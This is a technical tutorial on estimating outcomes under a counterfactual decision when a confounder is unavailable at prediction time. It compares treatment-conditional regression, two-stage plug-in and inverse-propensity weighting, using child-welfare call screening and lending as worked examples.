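# Predicting outcomes under a counterfactual decision: plug-in, weighted and doubly robust estimators, cross-fitting, and confidence intervals for prediction error

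## The prediction target, the data and the assumptions

Counterfactual prediction estimates what would happen to a case under a particular decision. The data are usually records of past cases, each with a description of the case, the decision made, and the outcome that followed. The outcomes that would have followed other decisions are missing. Because people rarely make such decisions at random, the cases missing the outcome for a given decision usually differ systematically from the cases where it was observed.

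Child-welfare call screening is a standard example. Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2020) report in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* that American hotlines receive over 4.1 million calls a year about possible child abuse or neglect. For each call, a worker decides whether to open an investigation into the family ("screen in") or not ("screen out"). Since August 2016, screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have had a statistical tool that uses the county's records on a family to compute a risk score from 1 to 20. In *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) describe how they built the second version. They had 82,211 records of referred children but developed the model on only the 45,801 that the county had screened in, because they wanted to predict whether a child would be removed from the home within two years, and this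 outcome is observed only for families under investigation.

The gap is wider in lending. A lender finds out whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, which computer scientists call the selective labels problem. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) uses 2012 records from the lending platform LendingClub, covering 53,367 issued loans and 337,277 rejected applications. Repayment is therefore observed for only about 14% of the applicants. A tool trained on these records still has to make sensible predictions for every new applicant, including the kind the lender used to reject.

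### Notation

Let $A$ be the decision, $a$ the decision of interest and $Y$ the recorded outcome. The potential outcome $Y^a$ is the outcome a case would have if decision $a$ were taken. Every case has one potential outcome for each possible decision, but the records contain at most one of them.

Two groups of variables describe a case. The predictors $V$ are whatever the tool may use at the moment it makes a prediction. The variables $Z$ are further confounders, meaning things that influenced both the past decisions and the outcomes, which the training data contain but the tool will not have in use. The quantity to learn is the target function

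$$\nu(v) = E[Y^a \mid V = v],$$

the mean of $Y^a$ among all cases with predictors $v$, whatever decision each of them actually got. Two more functions help in getting there. The propensity $\pi(v,z) = P(A = a \mid V = v, Z = z)$ is the probability that a case with these characteristics received decision $a$. The outcome regression $\mu(v,z) = E[Y^a \mid V = v, Z = z]$ is the mean of $Y^a$ given everything on record. Statisticians call $\pi$ and $\mu$ nuisance functions, since nobody wants them for their own sake.

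For most of what follows, let $a$ be "screen out". Let $Y$ be 1 if someone refers the same child to the hotline again within six months and 0 otherwise. $V$ is the family's history in the county's databases, and $Z$ is what the caller alleged. So $\nu(v)$ is the chance of a new referral within six months if the county screens out a referral for a family with history $v$.

### What has to be true of the records

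No quantity of data reveals $\nu$ without assumptions. The usual three are consistency, exchangeability and positivity, and each can fail in quite ordinary ways.

Consistency means that a case which received decision $a$ has $Y = Y^a$. It fails when one label covers several actions. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a county in the western United States where a screened-in referral goes down one of several tracks, including a less intrusive assessment. "Screen in" therefore covers more than one decision, and the recorded outcomes reflect the mix of tracks the county used. If that mix changes, so does the meaning of $Y^a$. Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2025), in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, expect hidden versions of a decision to be especially common where records accumulate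 passively, as in hospital systems. Consistency also fails when the decision about one case changes the outcome of another. An investigation of one child could easily affect a sibling, so Coston, Mishler and colleagues give all the children in a family the same decision value.

Exchangeability given $V$ and $Z$ means that, among cases with the same values of both, the decision is independent of the potential outcome, $Y^a \perp A \mid V, Z$. Suppose a screener opens an investigation because a caller sounds panicked, but doesn't record the panic. The screened-out families are then safer on average than investigated families with identical records, so their outcomes understate the risk of screening out all families with those records. This cannot be detected from the records. Coston and colleagues (2020) acknowledge that the assumption is untestable, but defend it for call screening because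 the data contain most of the information screeners use. Their argument is reasonable but doesn't prove that the assumption holds, and a later section covers how unrecorded confounders affect the results.

Positivity requires every kind of case to have had a real chance of receiving decision $a$, meaning that $\pi(V,Z) \geq \epsilon$ for some fixed $\epsilon > 0$. Pennsylvania law violates this assumption for some child welfare referrals when $a$ is "screen out". According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024), the county must investigate every referral that falls under the state's Child Protective Service statutes, which cover physical and sexual abuse. Screeners have discretion only over other referrals, such as those for neglect or truancy. The probability of being screened out is therefore zero for roughly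 a fifth of referrals, and the county has no data on what would happen if they were screened out.

One remedy is to drop such cases from the population. Coston, Mishler and colleagues recommend this, reasoning that nobody needs a risk score where the decision is already settled. That seems right when the law mandates the decision. It works less well for a lender with a hard cut-off on credit scores if the lender is considering relaxing that cut-off. Propensities that are very small but not zero cause a different problem, which is covered in the section on weighting.

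Cases at the time of use must also resemble the training cases with the same $V$, at least in the mean of $Y^a$, an assumption that often goes unstated. Barnatchez, Josey and colleagues (2026) state it separately in *Debiased Machine Learning for Conformal Prediction of Counterfactual Outcomes Under Runtime Confounding*. They consider it plausible when one site collects both datasets and less safe when a model is used at a different site. For example, a tool trained in one county could fail in another where the same administrative history goes with more serious allegations.

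### From the records to the target

Under these assumptions $\nu$ becomes something that the records can pin down, or in the technical phrase, the data identify it. Start with the outcome regression:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mu(v,z) &= E[Y^a \mid V=v, Z=z] && \text{(definition)} \\
&= E[Y^a \mid V=v, Z=z, A=a] && \text{(exchangeability)} \\
&= E[Y \mid V=v, Z=z, A=a] && \text{(consistency)}
\end{aligned}
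$$

Positivity guarantees that there are cases to average over in the last two lines. The last line contains only recorded quantities, so an ordinary regression among the cases that received $a$ can estimate it. The target then follows by averaging over $Z$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\nu(v) &= E[Y^a \mid V=v] && \text{(definition)} \\
&= E\big[\,E[Y^a \mid V,Z] \mid V=v\,\big] && \text{(iterated expectation)} \\
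&= E[\mu(V,Z) \mid V=v] && \text{(definition of } \mu)
\end{aligned}
$$

Iterated expectation is the rule that an overall mean equals the mean of the subgroup means, weighted by subgroup size. The outer average is over all cases with $V = v$, including those that received some other decision. We can't use the outcomes of those cases here, but we do use their values of $Z$ to determine how common each kind of case is.

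An equivalent expression skips $\mu$ and uses weights. Let $\mathbf{1}\{A=a\}$ equal 1 for cases that received $a$ and 0 for the rest. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
E\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}\{A=a\}}{\pi(V,Z)}\,Y \,\Big|\, V=v\right]
&= E\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}\{A=a\}}{\pi(V,Z)}\,Y^a \,\Big|\, V=v\right] && \text{(consistency)} \\
&= E\left[\frac{E[\mathbf{1}\{A=a\}\,Y^a \mid V,Z]}{\pi(V,Z)} \,\Big|\, V=v\right] && \text{(iterated expectation)} \\
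&= E\left[\frac{\pi(V,Z)\,\mu(V,Z)}{\pi(V,Z)} \,\Big|\, V=v\right] && \text{(exchangeability)} \\
&= \nu(v).
\end{aligned}
$$

A case that had a one-in-five chance of receiving the decision is counted five times, to represent itself and four similar cases that did not receive it. Boyer and colleagues derive both forms, and all the methods in the following sections start from one of them or a combination of the two.

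The example used throughout has 1,000 families with the same administrative history, so $V$ has a single value. Half of the calls about them contain a mild allegation ($Z = 0$) and half a grave one ($Z = 1$). If the county screens the call out, the chance of a new referral is $\mu = 0.2$ for the mild calls and $\mu = 0.6$ for the grave ones. Screeners screened out mild calls with probability $\pi = 0.8$ and grave calls with probability $\pi = 0.2$.

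| | $Z=0$ | $Z=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Families | 500 | 500 |
| Propensity $\pi$ | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Screened out | 400 | 100 |
| Outcome regression $\mu$ | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| New referrals among the screened-out | 80 | 60 |
| Weight $1/\pi$ | 1.25 | 5 |
| Weighted new referrals | 100 | 300 |

Averaging the outcome regression gives $\nu = 0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.4$. Weighting gives the same value, $(100 + 300)/1000 = 0.4$. A plain average over the screened-out families is lower, and the next section explains why.

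### Why a recorded confounder may be missing at use

Although $Z$ matters, the tool often cannot use it as an input. Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2021) named this situation runtime confounding in *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding*. It occurs when $V$ and $Z$ together account for past decisions, $V$ alone does not, and only $V$ is available when the tool has to predict. The paper lists three ways it can arise.

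Sometimes information is recorded but is not available in time for the prediction. A county may record its hotline calls but have case-management software that cannot run speech or language models on a call while the screener is still deciding. The tool that Haim and Vaithianathan studied likewise uses only history, not the facts in the current referral. In medicine, *LLM-Driven Treatment Effect Estimation Under Inference Time Text Confounding* (2025) covers the case where developers train on full clinical records but the deployed system gets only a patient's own written description.

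In other cases the variable is available but should not be used. For example, race may have influenced screeners' decisions, but a county may have good legal or ethical reasons to leave it out of a risk score. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding*, mention socioeconomic variables in clinical tools and protected attributes in setting credit limits.

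The last reason is complexity. A university that wants an interpretable model for student advising might allow grade averages as inputs but exclude information that a language model extracts from notes of advisers' meetings, even though those meetings affected both the advice and the results.

In all these situations, people commonly delete $Z$ from the training data as well. This is a mistake, because a variable that is banned from prediction may still be allowed in training, and both expressions for $\nu$ above require $Z$ only in training.

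Whether a variable belongs in $V$ or $Z$ is partly a design choice. The first version of the Allegheny tool did not use the allegations as predictors. Vaithianathan and colleagues added them in the second version, partly because screeners had always relied heavily on the allegation and found it odd that the score ignored it. This moved the allegations from $Z$ to $V$, along with any confounding they had caused.

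### Four quantities that resemble the target

Much confusion in this area comes from answering a similar question instead of the intended one. To compare these questions, we also assume in the example that an investigation lowers the chance of a new referral to 0.1 for both mild and grave allegations.

The risk under past practice, $E[Y \mid V = v]$, is the average observed outcome across screened-out and investigated families. Of the 1,000 families, 140 come back after a screen-out and 50 after an investigation, so the risk is 0.19. A screener who read 0.19 as the risk without an investigation would underestimate that risk by more than a factor of two. The 2020 simulation by Coston and colleagues has a gap of about the same size, with an observed rate of 0.17 against 0.40 under no treatment. Lin, Sperrin and colleagues (2021), in *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under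 hypothetical interventions*, describe the same problem in medicine. British guidelines suggest considering statins for anyone whose predicted ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease exceeds 10%. The decision depends on the risk without statins, but some patients in the development data start taking them during follow-up. Risk under past practice is still the right target for forecasting next year's caseload if nothing changes, or when the decision has no effect on the outcome.

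A treatment effect is a contrast, $E[Y^b - Y^a \mid V = v]$, where $b$ is the alternative decision. Here it is $0.1 - 0.4 = -0.3$. A family whose risk falls from 0.9 to 0.6 has the same effect but a much greater need. In the runtime-confounding paper, Coston and colleagues give the example of a doctor weighing an invasive procedure for two patients who would benefit equally, one of whom would probably recover without it. They add that for a loan, all that matters is whether default is unlikely enough under terms the lender could offer. Barnatchez and colleagues make a similar point about cheap treatments that are good enough. But an agency that wants to send its few investigators where they achieve the most needs the contrast, which a prediction for a single decision cannot supply. For example, a family whose risk is 0.9 under either decision gains nothing from a visit, despite its high risk.

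A policy is a rule for choosing decisions, and its value is the average outcome if everybody followed it. That value is one number for the whole rule, whereas $\nu$ is a function of $v$ for one fixed decision. In the example, screening out all 1,000 families has value 0.4 and tossing a fair coin for each has value 0.25 (lower is better here). Policy value and $\nu$ can be estimated with similar methods. When Kim and colleagues estimate the value of a rule that uses only $V$, their weights are the rule's probability of the decision given $V$ divided by the old decision-makers' probability of it given everything on record, much like the $1/\pi$ above.

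A risk score does not determine a policy, because people decide what to do with it. *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024) reports that supervisors in the county regularly override the tool's default decisions. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue that accurate predictions often fail to improve outcomes when institutions use them. Some field evidence also supports caution. In the county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied, software limits meant that screeners could see the score in morning sessions but not in the afternoon. Seeing the score lowered the screen-in rate for low-risk referrals but had no detectable effect on higher-risk ones, and its influence weakened over time. A good estimate of $\nu$ is therefore useful, but it does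 not prove that the tool does any good.

Finally, a retrospective counterfactual concerns a case whose outcome is already known. Suppose the county investigated a family and a new referral came anyway. We want to know whether one would have come without the investigation. The quantity is $E[Y^a \mid V = v, Y^b = 1]$. Of the 1,000 families, 100 would come back after an investigation and 400 after a screen-out. The records can establish both counts but not their overlap, because no family lived through both decisions. All of the 100 could be among the 400, or none of them, so the same data are consistent with any answer from 0 to 1. Bodik (2026), in *Retrospective Counterfactual Prediction by Conditioning on the Factual Outcome*, proves the general result and fills the gap by assuming a correlation between the two potential outcomes. The target function $\nu$ avoids this problem because it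 conditions only on what was there before the decision.

### Expected squared error and convergence rates

Comparing methods requires a measure of how far off a fitted model is. Write $\hat\nu$ for an estimate of $\nu$. Its expected squared error at $v$ is

$$E\big[(\hat\nu(v) - \nu(v))^2\big],$$

where the expectation runs over the random draw of training cases. A method can have a large error because it aims at the wrong number, or because its answer jumps around from one training sample to the next, and the squared error counts both.

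This differs from the error measured against outcomes, $E[(Y^a - \hat\nu(V))^2]$, which includes variation in the outcomes that no model can remove. In the example, a perfect model predicts 0.4 and still has an error of $0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.24$, because each outcome is 0 or 1. A model that predicts 0.3 has an error of 0.25, and the extra 0.01 is its squared distance from $\nu$, $(0.4 - 0.3)^2$.

A convergence rate describes how quickly the error shrinks as the number of training cases $n$ grows. If someone could observe $Y^a$ for $n$ of these families and take the average, the expected squared error would be $0.24/n$. This rate is $n^{-1}$, so doubling the data halves the error. Papers often quote its square root and call it a root-$n$ rate. Flexible regression methods, which do not assume a simple formula, converge more slowly. A standard result, which Coston and colleagues use in their analysis,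 gives a squared error of order $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+p)}$ for a function of $p$ inputs with smoothness $\beta$, roughly the number of derivatives it has. With $\beta = 2$ and four inputs, the rate is $n^{-1/2}$, so halving the error takes four times the data. With twenty inputs, the rate is $n^{-1/6}$, and it takes 64 times the data. In a county with four predictors in $V$ and sixteen more variables in $Z$, $\mu$ would therefore be much harder to learn than $\nu$, if the two functions are equally smooth.

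## Regression on the cases that received the decision, and the two-stage plug-in

The simplest way to predict an outcome under decision $a$ is to take the past cases that received $a$, discard the rest, and regress $Y$ on $V$. Coston and colleagues call this treatment-conditional regression and describe it as standard practice. The developers of the Allegheny tool did much the same when they trained it only on screened-in referrals. The method estimates

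$$\omega(v) = E[Y \mid A = a, V = v].$$

By consistency this equals $E[Y^a \mid A=a, V=v]$, which averages $Y^a$ only over the cases with $V=v$ that received $a$, whereas $\nu(v)$ averages it over all cases with $V=v$. In the running example, the county screened out 500 families and 140 of them came back, so $\omega = 140/500 = 0.28$, but the true value of $\nu$ is 0.40.

### Where the bias comes from

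Both quantities are averages of the same outcome regression $\mu$, taken over different mixes of $Z$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\omega(v) &= \int \mu(v,z)\, p(z \mid A=a, V=v)\, dz \\
\nu(v) &= \int \mu(v,z)\, p(z \mid V=v)\, dz
\end{aligned}
$$

Subtracting the second line from the first gives what Coston and colleagues call the pointwise confounding bias:

$$b(v) = \omega(v) - \nu(v) = \int \big[\,p(z \mid A=a, V=v) - p(z \mid V=v)\,\big]\,\mu(v,z)\, dz.$$

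Half of the families in the example had a grave allegation, but only a fifth of the screened-out families did, so the bias is $0.2 \times (0.8 - 0.5) + 0.6 \times (0.2 - 0.5) = -0.12$.

Bayes' rule turns the integral into a form that is easier to reason about:

$$b(v) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(\pi(V,Z),\, \mu(V,Z) \mid V=v\big)}{E[\pi(V,Z) \mid V=v]}.$$

So $Z$ biases the regression only if it affects both the decision and the outcome. In the example, investigated families have a 0.1 chance of a new referral whatever the caller alleged, so the same regression run on them correctly gives $50/500 = 0.1$, even though four-fifths of them had a grave allegation. The biases from two confounders can also offset each other.

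Coston and colleagues state that the bias is never zero under runtime confounding. This is true for a yes-or-no outcome at any $v$ where the decision depends on $Y^a$. But with a numerical outcome, the decision could depend on the spread of $Y^a$ and not on its mean, in which case the bias is zero.

### Why it understates baseline risk

Agencies usually intervene in the cases that look worst. Suppose that, among families with the same history, those who would come back after a screen-out were less likely to get one:

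$$P(A=a \mid V=v, Y^a=1) < P(A=a \mid V=v, Y^a=0).$$

The overall probability $P(A=a \mid V=v)$ is a weighted average of these two, so it is larger than the left-hand side. Bayes' rule then gives

$$
\begin{aligned}
\omega(v) &= P(Y^a=1 \mid V=v, A=a) \\
&= P(Y^a=1 \mid V=v)\,\frac{P(A=a \mid V=v, Y^a=1)}{P(A=a \mid V=v)} \\
&< P(Y^a=1 \mid V=v) = \nu(v).
\end{aligned}
$$

In the example, 400 of the 1,000 families would come back after a screen-out. The county screened out 140 of those 400, or 35%, compared with 50% of families overall. The ratio of these rates is 0.7, so the return rate among screened-out families is $0.7 \times 0.4 = 0.28$. Perversely, the better the screeners were at recognizing danger in a call, the lower the risk the model predicts after a screen-out.

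The same argument applies to lending, where $a$ is "grant the loan". If the lender granted loans to applicants who were safer in ways that $V$ misses, a model trained on those loans understates the default risk of applicants in general. When $a$ is the intervention, the model usually overstates risk instead, because the cases that received it were riskier.

This error can arise even when the decision has no effect, because the formula for $b(v)$ contains $\mu$ only for decision $a$. Suppose investigations in the example did nothing, so that grave calls led to a new referral 60% of the time either way. Treatment-conditional regression would still give 0.28 because it discards the investigated families, while a plain average over all 1,000 families would give the right answer, 0.40. A lender could not compute that average, because it has no outcomes for rejected applicants.

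*LLM-Driven Treatment Effect Estimation Under Inference Time Text Confounding* gives the bias of a treatment effect estimated in this way as the difference between two terms of the form above, one for each regression. In the original example, the regressions on investigated and screened-out families give an estimated change in risk of $0.1 - 0.28 = -0.18$. The true change is $-0.3$, so the county would underestimate the benefit of its investigations by 40%.

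A version of this problem arises in medical statistics when treatment decisions are made over time. To predict ten-year cardiovascular risk without statins, one might fit a model to patients who never started them. Sperrin, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *Using marginal structural models to adjust for treatment drop‐in*, warn that this can cause a "healthy survivor" bias, because patients who stay untreated probably had better risk factors later on than similar patients who began treatment. Those later risk factors correspond to $Z$ and are unavailable at the time of prediction. One could use records from before the treatment existed, but van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction meets causal inference*, note that such cohorts are rare and may differ from current patients in other important ways.

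### Why the usual checks miss it

More data do not help. Because $(x+y)^2 \leq 2x^2 + 2y^2$, the error of a fitted model $\hat\nu_{\mathrm{TCR}}$ satisfies

$$E\big[(\hat\nu_{\mathrm{TCR}}(v) - \nu(v))^2\big] \leq 2\,E\big[(\hat\nu_{\mathrm{TCR}}(v) - \omega(v))^2\big] + 2\,b(v)^2.$$

The first term is estimation error and shrinks as the sample grows, but the second, the squared bias, does not. With 500 screened-out families, the estimation error is $0.28 \times 0.72/500$, or about 0.0004, while the squared bias is 0.0144, about 36 times larger.

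Testing the model on held-out cases that received $a$ doesn't help either. Among the screened-out families, 28% come back, so a prediction of 0.28 looks perfectly calibrated. Its mean squared error on them is 0.202, against 0.216 for the correct prediction of 0.40. Over all 1,000 families, the wrong prediction has the larger error, 0.254 against 0.240. Vansteelandt and Morzywołek (2023) explain in *Orthogonal prediction of counterfactual outcomes* that least squares on the selected cases minimises $E[(Y^a - m(V))^2 \mid A=a]$ over candidate models $m$, which is the error among those cases and not in the population.

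Pajouheshnia, Peelen and colleagues (2017), in *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model*, simulated the medical equivalent. They excluded treated patients and then tested models meant to predict untreated risk. This gave correct estimates of performance only when treatment was random. When doctors had treated the high-risk patients, the remaining patients were more alike and harder to tell apart, so the models appeared less discriminating than they were.

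### Imputing the missing confounder

Predicting $Z$ from $V$ and adding the prediction $f(V)$ as an input does not change the bias. The prediction contains no information beyond $V$, so $E[Y \mid A=a, V=v, f(v)] = \omega(v)$. In the example, all the families have the same history, so the added column would contain the same imputed allegation in every row.

A different procedure trains $\hat\mu$ on the real $Z$ and substitutes an imputed value only at the time of use. This works only in special cases. Substituting the most likely allegation gives 0.2 or 0.6, depending on how one breaks the tie. Substituting the average, $Z = 0.5$, gives 0.40 if $\hat\mu$ is linear in $Z$ but 0.38 if it is a logistic regression, because applying a nonlinear function to the average input generally doesn't give its average output. One needs the average of $\mu$ over the values that $Z$ takes among all cases with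 the same $V$, which the plug-in method below computes.

### When the simple regression is right

If $V$ already contains every confounder, then $Y^a \perp A \mid V$ and $\omega = \nu$. Coston and colleagues assumed this in their earlier paper on risk assessments, where details of the call were among the predictors. Any standard classifier trained on the baseline cases then estimates the right quantity, so a second stage is unnecessary. The same is true if the decisions were random given $V$, or if $Z$ is unrelated to the outcome given $V$.

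Even then, the distribution of $V$ among the selected cases may differ from that in the whole population. A flexible model with enough data can handle this, but a rigid one, such as a straight line fitted to a curve, will fit best where the selected cases are concentrated, which may not be where the tool needs to be accurate. When the sample is small or the model form is doubtful, Coston and colleagues suggest reweighting the selected cases to resemble the whole population.

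### The plug-in method

The plug-in method follows the identity $\nu(v) = E[\mu(V,Z) \mid V=v]$ quite literally.

1. Among the cases that received $a$, regress $Y$ on $V$ and $Z$. Call the fitted function $\hat\mu(v,z)$.
2. Compute $\hat\mu(V,Z)$ for every case, whatever decision it received, and regress these values on $V$ alone. The result is $\hat\nu_{\mathrm{PL}}(v)$.

The deployed tool contains only the second function, so it does not need $Z$. The first-stage model can therefore be opaque even if the agency requires a simple final score.

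In the example, stage 1 estimates return rates of $80/400 = 0.2$ for mild calls and $60/100 = 0.6$ for grave calls. Stage 2 assigns these values to all 500 mild and all 500 grave calls and averages them, which gives 0.40. Stage 2 must use all the cases, because averaging over only the 500 screened-out families gives $(400 \times 0.2 + 100 \times 0.6)/500 = 0.28$ again.

This approach has several variants. Boyer and colleagues mention modelling the distribution of the full covariates given the predictors and averaging $\hat\mu$ over it. Another option is to simulate outcomes from $\hat\mu$ and fit the second model to those, which has the practical advantage of keeping a yes-or-no outcome yes or no. Vansteelandt and Morzywołek consider keeping the real $Y$ for cases that received $a$ and filling in $\hat\mu$ only for the others.

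The two-stage recipe assumes that $Z$ predates the decision. When patients can start statins at any time, their later risk factors partly result from earlier treatment, and Sperrin and colleagues use weighted models designed for repeated decisions. The recipe works for means but not for quantiles, as Barnatchez and colleagues point out. In the example, the median outcome is 0 for mild calls and 1 for grave ones. Averaging the medians gives 0.5, but the median over all the families is 0.

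### How errors in the first stage carry over

Suppose the stage 1 estimate for grave calls is slightly too low, with $\hat\mu(1) = 0.5$ instead of 0.6. The plug-in estimate becomes $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.35$ instead of 0.4, so an error of $-0.1$ on half of the families produces an error of $-0.05$ in the final estimate. Stage 2 cannot correct this error because it uses no outcomes, only the output of stage 1. Adding a million families with recorded histories and allegations to stage 2 would make the estimate more precise, but it would still center on 0.35.

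Such a mistake is quite likely because Stage 1 learns from 400 mild calls and only 100 grave ones, and an algorithm that smooths its predictions tends to pull those for the smaller group towards those for the larger. Vansteelandt and Morzywołek describe the general problem as oversmoothing "in the wrong parts of the data". The algorithm weights errors by how common each kind of case is among those that received $a$, where grave calls make up 20%, but the quantity being estimated depends on the whole population, where they make up 50%. Keeping the real outcomes of the screened-out families only moves the estimate from 0.35 to 0.36, because 400 of the 500 grave calls still need a filled-in value.

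Coston and colleagues bound the error as follows:

$$E\big[(\hat\nu_{\mathrm{PL}}(v) - \nu(v))^2\big] \lesssim E\big[(\tilde\nu(v) - \nu(v))^2\big] + E\big[(\hat\mu(V,Z) - \mu(V,Z))^2 \mid V=v\big]$$

The sign $\lesssim$ means "at most a constant times", where the constant does not depend on the sample size. In the first term, $\tilde\nu$ is the oracle, the function that the same second-stage regression would produce from the true $Y^a$ of every case. This term is the unavoidable error from learning $\nu$ from a finite sample. For a plain average over the 1,000 families, it is $0.24/1000 = 0.00024$.

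The second term is the squared error of $\hat\mu$, averaged over the values of $Z$ among cases with predictors $v$. It appears because the first stage shifts the final answer by $E[\hat\mu - \mu \mid V=v]$, and the square of an average is at most the average of the squares. With $\hat\mu(1) = 0.5$, the shift is $-0.05$ and its square is 0.0025, while the term in the bound is $0.5 \times 0.1^2 = 0.005$. The bound is therefore loose when errors cancel. If stage 1 also overestimated the mild calls by 0.1, the final answer would be exactly right, but the term would double to 0.01.

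The bound requires the two stages to use separate cases, as a later section explains, and the second-stage regression to be stable. Stability means that adding a constant to every outcome raises the predictions by the same constant, and that two outcomes with the same conditional mean lead to errors of the same order. Local averaging methods meet the second condition, but linear regression may not. Kennedy (2020), *Towards Optimal Doubly Robust Estimation of Heterogeneous Causal Effects*, provides the general result behind the bound. The current version of the paper uses a different stability condition that covers linear regression, smoothing splines and some random forests.

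With a single two-valued confounder, the added error is modest. If stage 1 takes the return rate in each group, the plug-in's expected squared error in the example is about 0.00074. That is three times the oracle's error and a twentieth of the 0.0148 from treatment-conditional regression.

### Why it solves a harder problem than necessary

The comparison changes when $Z$ is high-dimensional. The tool uses only $\nu$, a function of $V$, but the plug-in must first estimate $\mu$, a function of both $V$ and $Z$. In a plain-language account of the method, Coston gives the example where $Z$ is the words spoken in the hotline call. Stage 1 must estimate how everything a caller might say affects the chance of a new referral, and stage 2 averages out nearly all of that detail.

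For the county with four predictors and sixteen further confounders, the convergence rates from the previous section give a bound of order $n^{-1/2} + n^{-1/6}$ for the two-stage plug-in. At 10,000 cases, ignoring constants, the terms are 0.01 and 0.22, so almost all of the bound comes from estimating the first-stage regression on all twenty variables, which is only an intermediate step. The corresponding bound for treatment-conditional regression is $n^{-1/2} + b(v)^2$, or about 0.024 with the bias from the example. These upper bounds leave out the constants, so comparing them proves little about any real dataset, but it shows how a biased method could have a smaller error than a valid one.

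The number of variables matters less if most of them are irrelevant. For a linear model in which only $k$ of $d$ variables matter, Coston and colleagues use a squared error of $k^2\sqrt{\log d / n}$. Suppose $\nu$ depends on 25 of 400 predictors, and $\mu$ depends on those 25 plus 20 of 100 further confounders. The first-stage term is then about 3.3 times the oracle term, almost entirely because it involves 45 relevant variables instead of 25. If all 100 further confounders had been irrelevant, the first-stage term would have been less than 2% larger than the oracle term.

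The plug-in is a reasonable choice when $\mu$ is about as easy to learn as $\nu$, for instance because $Z$ adds only a few variables to a long list of predictors. Kennedy similarly argues that a plug-in suffices for treatment effects unless the effect is simpler than the outcome regressions used to estimate it. But averaging over $Z$ often makes $\nu$ simpler than $\mu$. Particular allegations may raise or lower the risk abruptly while the average risk changes gradually with a family's history, and the plug-in has to estimate every jump before averaging over them. It also doesn't use the propensity $\pi$, which may be much easier to learn than $\mu$ in a county where screeners follow written rules.

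## Inverse-propensity weighting

Inverse-propensity weighting uses the propensity $\pi$ and needs no outcome regression. It starts from the weighted expression for $\nu$ in the first section, where weights of $1/\pi(V,Z)$ make the cases that received decision $a$ represent all cases. In the running example, weights of 1.25 for mild calls and 5 for grave ones restore the even mix of the whole population.

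Lin, Poppe and colleagues (2024), in *Making predictions under interventions*, used such weights on primary-care records from New Zealand. To see who had, for example, stopped smoking, the analysis needed a follow-up visit within two years, and only 110,250 of the 453,451 patients had one. Of the patients with a visit, 29% had diabetes, against 5% of the others. If diabetes were the only difference, each followed-up patient with diabetes would count as about 1.6 patients and each one without it as about 5.1. The study needed only an average effect for each intervention, whereas a prediction tool needs a function of $V$. The weights can be used in two ways to estimate that function.

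### Pseudo-outcome regression and the weighted fit

Both methods begin by regressing $\mathbf{1}\{A=a\}$ on $V$ and $Z$ over all cases, which gives $\hat\pi$.

Pseudo-outcome regression then computes a stand-in for $Y^a$ for every case,

$$\hat\xi = \frac{\mathbf{1}\{A=a\}\,Y}{\hat\pi(V,Z)},$$

and regresses it on $V$. Cases that received another decision get a zero. With the true propensity in the example, 860 families have a pseudo-outcome of 0, 80 have 1.25 and 60 have 5. No single value looks much like an outcome, but the average is 0.4.

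The weighted fit keeps only the cases that received $a$, with their real outcomes, and chooses the function $m$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i:\,A_i=a} \frac{(Y_i - m(V_i))^2}{\hat\pi(V_i,Z_i)}.$$

Boyer and colleagues point out that standard software can do this, since most regression programs accept weights.

With the true propensity, the two methods aim at the same function. For any candidate $m$,

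$$
\begin{aligned}
E\big[(\xi - m(V))^2\big] &= E\big[(\nu(V)-m(V))^2\big] + E\big[\mathrm{Var}(\xi \mid V)\big] \\
E\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}\{A=a\}}{\pi(V,Z)}(Y-m(V))^2\right] &= E\big[(Y^a-m(V))^2\big] \\
&= E\big[(\nu(V)-m(V))^2\big] + E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y^a \mid V)\big]
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line holds because $\xi$ has conditional mean $\nu(V)$. The second applies the weighting identity to the squared error instead of to $Y$. The variance terms do not involve $m$, so both methods pick the candidate closest to $\nu$ on average over the whole population. This holds even if $\nu$ is not among the candidates. If an agency requires a straight line and $\nu$ is curved, both methods estimate the best straight line for all cases, whereas an unweighted regression on the selected cases estimates the best line for those cases.

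Boyer and colleagues simulated a curved relationship and fitted straight lines to it. The weighted line had a mean squared error of 15.0 under the decision of interest, against 17.5 for an unweighted line. This comparison slightly favors weighting, because the unweighted line was fitted to both treated and untreated cases and so estimated the risk under past practice.

The equivalence depends on squared loss. The weighted fit also works with other losses, including those for quantiles such as the median, and Barnatchez and colleagues derive valid losses for quantile regression under runtime confounding. Pseudo-outcomes don't work for quantiles. If 90% of the families in the example would come back after a screen-out, whatever the allegation, the median outcome would be 1. But only 45% of the pseudo-outcomes would be above zero, so their median would be 0.

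### Variance, and why the weighted fit is steadier

Pseudo-outcomes are noisy even with the true propensity. For a yes-or-no outcome,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\xi \mid V=v) = E\left[\frac{\mu(V,Z)}{\pi(V,Z)} \,\Big|\, V=v\right] - \nu(v)^2.$$

In the example, this variance is $0.5 \times 0.2/0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.6/0.2 - 0.16 = 1.465$, compared with 0.24 for $Y^a$. Averaging pseudo-outcomes therefore takes about six times as many families as averaging true potential outcomes for the same precision.

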